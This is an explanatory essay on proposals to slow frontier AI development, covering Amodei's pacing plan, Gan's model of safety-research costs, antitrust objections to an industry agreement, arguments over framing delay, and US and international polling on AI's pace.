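About 62 million people die each year. For a rough calculation, suppose that AI would prevent half of those deaths and that pacing delays the cures by a year that is never made up. The delay would then lead to 31 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8.2 billion people, so the year of pacing would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Preventing a few hundred billion dollars of damage to computers would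 not come close to justifying the delay. Amodei's case therefore depends on the worse disasters he expects from later systems.

Pacing might also delay cures by less than a year. Laboratories could keep using the models they have, and new drugs already spend years in trials and review. In June, Amodei suggested reforms to help the FDA approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If those reforms shortened the process by a year, they could offset a year's delay in the models that discover the drugs.

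### From an essay to proposals for a law

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was the notable exception. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, writes that he wants no part of one. OPEC is the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production to support prices.

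The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators across the industry, but it has moral rather than legal force. If a company wanted to remove its evaluators, nobody could use the accord to legally prevent it.

Two months later Amodei asked for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes a law with five elements:

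- duties to assess the risks of models;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing of the frontier as a whole.

By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote that it had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also admits to a tension in the company's strategy, since staying in the lead gives it more influence on how its rivals behave but makes the whole field move faster.

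### Gan's model of what pacing costs

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the tradeoff in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He imagines a regulator who makes two promises. The first is to cap the chance in any month that people permanently lose control of AI. The second is to delay no advance in AI by more than 12 months, because a foreign rival could take the lead by then. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody knows.

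Gan's scenario begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger 5.84 times (2 to the power of 5.84 is about 57). If a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.94 months. The shortest possible time is therefore

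5.84 × 2.94 ≈ 17.2 months

The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research is only *a* times as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes 17.2/*a* months, and it fits within the deadline only if

*a* ≥ 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57

A regulator who can't rule out a productivity below 57 per cent of the assumed level can't guarantee both promises under any rule.

In practice the regulator needs more than that, since a company that used all its computing power for safety research would never improve its models. Gan describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69. For the first year the company does only safety research. It then develops its models at the original speed, a year behind schedule. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

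| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it guarantee both promises? | AI services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 (as assumed) | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

In the scenario, delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent at full speed to 8 per cent, with a loss of 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. But customers would get no services for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is modest only because AI improves so quickly that most of the value comes later. A company without paying customers for that long would need outside funding to survive. However, Gan measures the lost services as if everyone survived in either case. Allowing for the chance of catastrophe would make full speed look much worse.

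The inputs are judgements, not measurements. The 75 per cent risk, the 18 months and the 12-month deadline come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The productivity of safety research also comes from the group indirectly, because Gan chose a value that would reproduce its view that a system of outside safety reviews could lower the risk to about 40 per cent. He also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed were 5 per cent, society would still lose 13 per cent of services under the same policy, but the risk would fall by less than five percentage points.

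If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm. In one version, a company cuts the computing power it uses to improve its models and takes 30 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe rises by 5.4 points because people live with dangerous systems for longer. In Gan's terms, Amodei believes that the productivity of safety research was close to zero in 2023 and is high now. He may well be right, but a regulator would still not know whether productivity is above 0.69.

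### Why an agreed pace may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices or limit output, whatever their motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. A plan to test models jointly would probably pass, but a plan to improve them more slowly looks more like a limit on output, because customers would get less than competition would have given them.

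Good intentions may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work. One of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent the authorities from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

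Agreements to slow innovation can also make products more dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The case ended in a settlement.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of paying users nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They cite the other executives' responses to Amodei and the employees' July statement on pacing as evidence.

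A successful antitrust plaintiff can collect three times the loss. If ten million subscribers paid $240 a year and the slowdown made the service 5 per cent less valuable, they would lose $120 million a year and the companies would owe them $360 million.

The plaintiffs will have difficulty showing that there was an agreement. Executives who endorse the same policy in public have not necessarily promised each other to hold back any model. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say they don't object to such joint requests, or to each company deciding for itself to slow down.

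### The relief that companies wanted

An antitrust exemption lets competitors coordinate in ways that competition law would otherwise forbid. The idea of one for AI safety is older than Amodei's proposal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust cases may deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when the benefits are clear. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026.

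In his September essay, Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company.

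An exemption is only one way to remove the legal risk.

| Form of relief | Who provides it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Congress | Can block federal, state and private cases against the conduct it covers |
| General guidance | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explains how federal officials will judge cooperation |
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | Justice Department or FTC | Tells companies how officials regard one particular plan |
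| Speed limit in law | Congress | Sets the pace directly, so companies need no agreement about it |

Most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought an ordinary standards organisation could do the work under existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller agrees that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. An article in Lawfare suggests a safe harbour, a legal protection for defined conduct, modelled on the exemption companies already have for sharing cybersecurity threat information.

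Companies would prefer an exemption partly because guidance and review letters indicate how federal officials intend to act but don't stop customers from suing. A letter from the Justice Department would not have blocked the subscribers' case. State attorneys general can also bring antitrust cases. According to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, they have asked federal officials for flexible enforcement that looks at the facts of each collaboration, which would give companies little certainty in advance.

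### The charge that slowing forms a cartel

A slowdown can raise profits whatever its purpose. Suppose three companies each spend $20 billion a year improving their models, mainly to keep up with one another. If they agree to halve that spending, each saves $10 billion, and customers can't avoid the slowdown by switching between them. The incumbents, here the leading AI companies, gain at their customers' expense.

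Critics on the right and the left have made this charge. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative Patriot Post, tells AI companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They still see a place for safety talks and propose a structure for them until Washington provides real leadership.

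The law professor Zephyr Teachout gives a fuller argument in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She writes that companies don't need to collude to share safety information, and that immunity would weaken the liability rules that already discourage dangerous products. Investors avoid companies that could face enormous damages, so a developer that warns of catastrophe should find it hard to raise money, but a cartel could escape that pressure. She also wants many enforcers, including state officials and private citizens, so that capturing one federal agency would not give the industry control over all enforcement.

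Teachout is persuasive about information sharing and about the danger of relying on one regulator. Liability is a weaker protection against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. In Choi and colleagues' model, even a well-chosen level of liability doesn't stop two rivals from releasing too early.

One way to tell a safety agreement from a cartel is to look at how the companies use the resources it frees. If the three companies had to spend their $10 billion savings on safety research, the extra profit would disappear. The use of these resources also affects safety. In Gan's model, companies learn about 2.2 times as fast as usual during a pause if they move the freed computing power into safety research, but only half as fast if they use all their computing power to serve customers. This requirement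 would be hard to enforce, since outsiders can't easily tell research that makes a model safer from research that makes it more capable.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that Amodei's concern is sincere. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for slowing it down. He thinks all of the proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

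Karpf's best argument is that the embedded evaluators would have reasons to go easy on Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit among people earning several times as much and might soon apply to join them. If the company's own backers paid the evaluators equally well, the evaluators would have a different reason to be lenient. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

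These problems call for a law that guarantees evaluators' access and requires that they be paid from a source the company doesn't control. Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei asked governments in the same essay to require embedded evaluators. But a legal duty to do what Anthropic already does would add little to Anthropic's burden, and Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". An anti-incumbent critic would object that such a slowdown keeps the leading companies in the lead.

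Former FTC chair Lina Khan has argued that the commission could enforce existing rules against AI companies much more aggressively and hold them liable for the harm their products cause. Officials could start without waiting for Congress. But such cases usually come after the harm has occurred, so enforcement could not replace a limit meant to prevent an irreversible disaster.

The attorneys general of 25 states and territories and the District of Columbia support a slower pace, but want public authorities to be in charge. In a letter to Congress that the Illinois attorney general announced on 24 September, the bipartisan group asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led investigations of incidents, with the findings made public, and safety decisions by experienced people who are free from pressure to maximise profit. The group also wants international cooperation to pace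 AI and a guarantee that federal law will not override state laws. The announcement does not mention an antitrust exemption, but the group's demands are hard to reconcile with companies setting the pace in private talks.

### Whether a company can slow down alone

Supporters of coordination reply that a company can't hold back for long while its rivals go ahead. The employees who signed the July statement described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. A Lawfare article quotes a leading developer as expecting that it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The two rivals in Choi and colleagues' example are in the same position.

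The subscribers who sued want each company to take individual responsibility instead. That can work for short delays. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks, and OpenAI shelved a finished model, both without an agreement. Companies acting alone are much less likely to delay for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, since a company could lose most of its customers in that time.

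Competition from outsiders also makes a voluntary cartel unstable. If four companies slowed down while Meta and the Chinese developers did not, customers could leave, and the four would lose their lead. The leaders would benefit much more from a legal limit that applied to everyone, though how much would depend on its design. A cap on the capability of the best models would let challengers catch up, whereas a rule that slowed every company by the same proportion would keep the current leaders ahead.

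Government supervision could address part of the cartel charge if officials approved the limits, attended the meetings, published the terms and set an end date. In September, Amodei asked for less, writing that the government would not need to take part in the companies' discussions. His November principles come closer to what the critics want, because a company that obeys a speed limit set by federal law isn't colluding. But Congress would have to pass that law, and it has not passed even the weaker bills on frontier safety.

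### Too weak for some, useful to accelerationists

The AI Futures Project finds Amodei's plan too weak. Its proposals, published in August 2026, include figures that a regulator could enforce. One would have outside assessors hold each company to a 1 per cent monthly risk of existential catastrophe. Another would reserve at least 70 per cent of a company's computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving no more than 5 per cent for improving its models. A third proposal would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Amodei's three steps include no such figures, so companies could adopt them and barely slow down.

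Even a numerical limit on monthly risk can allow a high total risk. Gan calculates that if three companies each stayed at a ceiling of about a 1.6 per cent risk of catastrophe per month, the total risk over 30 months could reach 77 per cent. His safer policies have a much lower total risk because they keep the monthly risk well below the ceiling for most of that time.

Venkatesh Rao, a writer on technology, defends pacing on accelerationist grounds, although accelerationists generally want technology to advance as fast as possible. A slowdown could serve that goal if it prevented a disaster that would lead the public to demand a ban. For example, if pacing delayed progress by one year and a ban would delay it by ten, pacing would save time on average as long as it lowered the chance of a ban by more than ten percentage points.

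## How each side frames delay, and what the public says

Venkatesh Rao's defence of pacing assumes that a disaster could lead the public to demand a ban on AI. Investors, politicians and campaigners are already competing to shape what people think of delay. Some say it kills patients, and others say it is the only chance voters will get to decide.

### Lives, China and control

The best-known claim that delaying AI costs lives comes from Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who later helped fund Leading the Future. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 16 October 2023 argues that AI can save lives "if we let it", a line quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Fortune (2023) quoted a stronger line: "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Andreessen called deaths "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that was stopped from existing.

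The next day, another Fortune article asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the deaths AI might cause. The first question is fair but doesn't settle much, because a pause on frontier models could delay drugs that researchers would have found with better general models, though it would not have affected the software in the Swedish mammography trial.

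Other advocates of speed cite competition with China. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing in May 2025 that "America has to beat China in the AI race", one of several such statements that Abiri collects. People can share this concern and still call for rules. In his farewell address that January, President Biden said that America must lead China in AI, but also warned of new threats unless safeguards were in place.

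Advocates of slowing AI talk about control. In September 2026 the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said "we need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). He wanted mandatory safeguards and testing. Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar have gone further, proposing to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets the rules.

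### The dispute over the baseline

Suppose an AI system would save 1,000 lives a year and its launch slips by a year. Someone who treats fast deployment as normal will say the delay takes 1,000 lives. Someone who thinks a company needs the public's permission will say that people can't lose what they never had, and that launching without permission takes away their safety or their say in the decision. Both compare the same two futures, and the number of deaths in each doesn't depend on which one they treat as normal.

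The baseline still matters because it determines which side has to justify its position. Under the version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 2017, Adam Thierer and colleagues argued for the opposite default in AI, "permissionless innovation", under which anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance must explain why.

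Under existing law, a drug company needs approval before it sells anything, while a chatbot company can usually launch without approval and operate until someone stops it. Italians lost a service they were already using when ChatGPT became unavailable, but New Yorkers are waiting for robotaxis they never had. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain of the same size, so a ban after launch will usually cause more anger than a slow permit, even if both do equal harm.

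Neither default is neutral, and legislators chose most such defaults before frontier models existed. People can avoid the problem by comparing the outcomes without calling either one a loss. That works for lives and money, but it doesn't settle who had the right to decide.

### Whether slowing research kills patients

Critics of the word "murder" reply that the disease kills the patient, and that slowing AI may fail to prevent deaths but does not cause them. A person with cancer can sue the factory that released the carcinogen, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding a cure, or the agency that refused a grant. Strangers generally have no right to research that a scientist hasn't done. Bostrom avoids the accusation in his timing model by writing of the "cost" of delay.

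Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, think this distinction doesn't matter. Matthew Barnett argues that if someone stops a cure from reaching him before his cancer kills him, he is dead regardless of what people call it or whether anyone can sue.

Barnett also makes an argument that non-consequentialists can accept. A gunman who forces a surgeon to abandon an operation harms the patient. Barnett argues that a legal pause is more like the gunman than like a scientist who retires, because it would use force against companies that want to develop cures.

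This is a good answer to the claim that slowing AI merely withholds help. But the reason for blocking a rescue also matters. A police officer who stops a private ambulance from driving through a crowded playground also blocks a rescue, and few people would call that murder. Whether a pause is more like the gunman or the officer depends on how much danger the AI poses to everyone else, which is what the two sides disagree about.

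The consequentialist reply also has implications that Andreessen might not welcome. If failing to save someone is as bad as killing them, an investor who backs a video game instead of a cancer start-up bears serious blame for any deaths the start-up might have prevented. Deaths from launching AI too early also count as much as deaths from launching it too late.

### Biases that each side finds in the other

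Advocates of speed accuse their opponents of status quo bias, an unreasoned preference for things as they are. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated the bias in 1988 by showing that people were more likely to choose an investment if they already held it. But the status quo in AI is rapid progress, so someone who opposes any change to today's pace may have the same bias.

A second charge is omission bias, the tendency to blame people more for harm they cause than for harm they allow. In a 1990 experiment by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, many people rejected a vaccine that would kill fewer children than the disease it prevented. A regulator with this bias would hold back useful AI for too long. The same bias can also lead a legislature to leave a needed law unpassed, because voters may not blame it for harm the law would have prevented.

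People also care more about victims they can identify. The woman dragged by a Cruise car in San Francisco got far more attention than the passengers safer cars might have saved, and drug regulators face the same imbalance. Nobody can name the victims of a future catastrophe either, so the bias favours delay after a visible accident but speed when the danger is still hypothetical.

Advocates of slowing accuse the industry of motivated optimism, meaning that it believes what is profitable to believe. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, and the leaders of AI companies can become much richer if they launch sooner. Taxi drivers and people who work for safety organisations also have interests at stake. Each side usually points only to the other's interests. Such interests are a reason to check an argument more carefully, but they do not show that its conclusion is false.

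### The reversal test

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), which is mainly about whether to enhance human intelligence. People who think that increasing something would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, must explain why the present amount is about the best. If they can't, they may be biased toward the status quo.

Applying the test to AI means asking people who oppose slowing down whether they would also oppose going twice as fast. It challenges only those who think today's pace is about right. They will find that view hard to justify, because competition between companies sets the pace, and in the economic models competition can make companies release products too early or too late. The test raises no suspicion about someone who wants to slow down and would prefer to have started earlier, or about an accelerationist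 who always wants more speed.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. Suppose a chip shortage is about to halve the speed of AI progress, and engineers can cancel the effect with more efficient software. Someone who likes today's pace should want the software. When the shortage ends, keeping the software would make progress faster than it is today. A person who would keep it anyway has no real objection to a faster pace.

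The test works less well for AI's pace than for a fixed quantity. If progress is speeding up, "no change" could mean freezing AI's abilities, holding the current speed or letting the speed keep rising. Two people who both defend the status quo could therefore want very different policies.

Bostrom and Ord, who proposed the reversal test, accept that the risks of a change can be a good reason to avoid it. The risks of speeding up and slowing down AI aren't equal, because a slowdown is easier to reverse than extinction. Applying the test to AI also means treating pace as a single quantity, when someone might reasonably want faster medical AI and slower frontier models.

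### What people say about the pace

The newest polls find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The Associated Press story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), gives the exact answer options. Pew Research Center asked nearly the same question seven months earlier but let people say they weren't sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

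| | AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | Pew, 17–23 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 64% | 63% |
| About right | 27% | 19% |
| Too slow | 8% | 2% |
| Not sure | Not offered | 16% |

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The share answering "too fast" was almost the same in both polls, so the AP-NORC result probably doesn't come from undecided people who had to choose an answer. The similarity also suggests that the attack on Hugging Face in July and Amodei's essay in September barely changed the overall share. Most people who answered "too fast" had probably made up their minds before AI executives began to agree with them.

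Americans tend to prefer slowing AI development to stopping it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, offered four views on what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was the choice of 47 per cent, while 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

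Polls that don't offer the milder option can make a halt look much more popular. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found in a survey that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Another Common Dreams article reports that more than two-thirds of likely voters backed the Sanders and Casar proposal in a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress.

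In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 per cent picked humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent picked AI agents acting by themselves. Slower development might give researchers time to fix the agents, but it would do less to prevent misuse of models already on sale.

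Outside the United States, opinion is more balanced. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness about AI were nearly equal, and that the same people often felt both. People in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited, and those in Europe and North America more nervous. Someone can be nervous about AI and still want it soon, so these answers don't show how quickly people want it deployed.

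### When the question mentions a cost

When a survey asks only about pace, people can choose safety without giving anything up, so several surveys also mention the possible downsides of a slowdown. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The same poll found that 81 per cent thought safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 per cent thought the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). The gap was smaller in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), where 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

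"Innovation" is a vague way to describe the cost of delay. Someone might accept less innovation but hesitate if the question described patients dying before a cure arrived. A survey experiment could test this by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of the question.

Experiments with more general messages have had mixed results. Bingaman and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed some Americans one sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Of that group, 59 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who read no message and 55 per cent of those who read that AI could end humanity. In a May 2024 survey of 3,165 Americans, researchers gave some participants a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks. The articles did influence beliefs about AI and support for developing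 it. Neither group of researchers told participants how many people would die because of a delay.

Mentioning China does not seem to turn most Americans against regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

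Many Americans still care about competition with China. Gallup found that 79 per cent think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but most would choose safety rules over that lead if the two conflicted. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important.

None of these polls included a comparison group that got the same question without the mention of China, so they can't show how much the mention changed people's answers. An older experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, did vary the arguments people read, though it was about military AI. Most of the arguments made little difference. The exception was a warning about the dangers of an arms race, which lowered support for spending more on military AI.

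### When the question names who is in charge

The largest experiment on who should be in charge comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare, then chose between two invented proposals for regulating it. To measure how much each feature affected people's choices, the researchers randomly varied whether the proposals put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

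Putting safety ahead of innovation made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, at about 56 per cent against 44. That margin is much narrower than Quinnipiac's 81 to 14. One likely reason is that Quinnipiac's respondents could endorse a principle by itself, while people in the experiment had to weigh it against other features of a policy.

Government control had only about a quarter of that effect, or some 3 points. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to companies. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference either. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of demand for safety than of demand for public oversight. Well-educated people with high incomes and professional jobs cared less than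 others about putting safety first, but more about government control.

The Future of Life Institute asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked as the top three, ahead of the companies building it. The institute has a position to promote, but the low rank of companies is consistent with Lundgren and Tallberg's result for the United States.

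### Slower AI, with nobody trusted to slow it

Many Americans want a slowdown but distrust the company leaders who could bring one about. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 86 per cent supported the safety standards, at least 60 per cent must have held both views (74 + 86 − 100 = 60). This distrust is a problem for any plan in which companies set the pace among themselves, although the poll did not ask about Amodei's proposal.

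Trust in government is little higher. Fox News found that 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, reported that only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 per cent, and Singapore's share was 81 per cent. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

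People can distrust the government and still want it to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 per cent of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some people may distrust the government on AI because it has done so little. Others may expect it to write bad rules or to favour the industry. A politician could regain the first group's trust by passing a law, but the second group would also care who wrote it.

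People with strong opinions about AI also won't necessarily vote on them. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).
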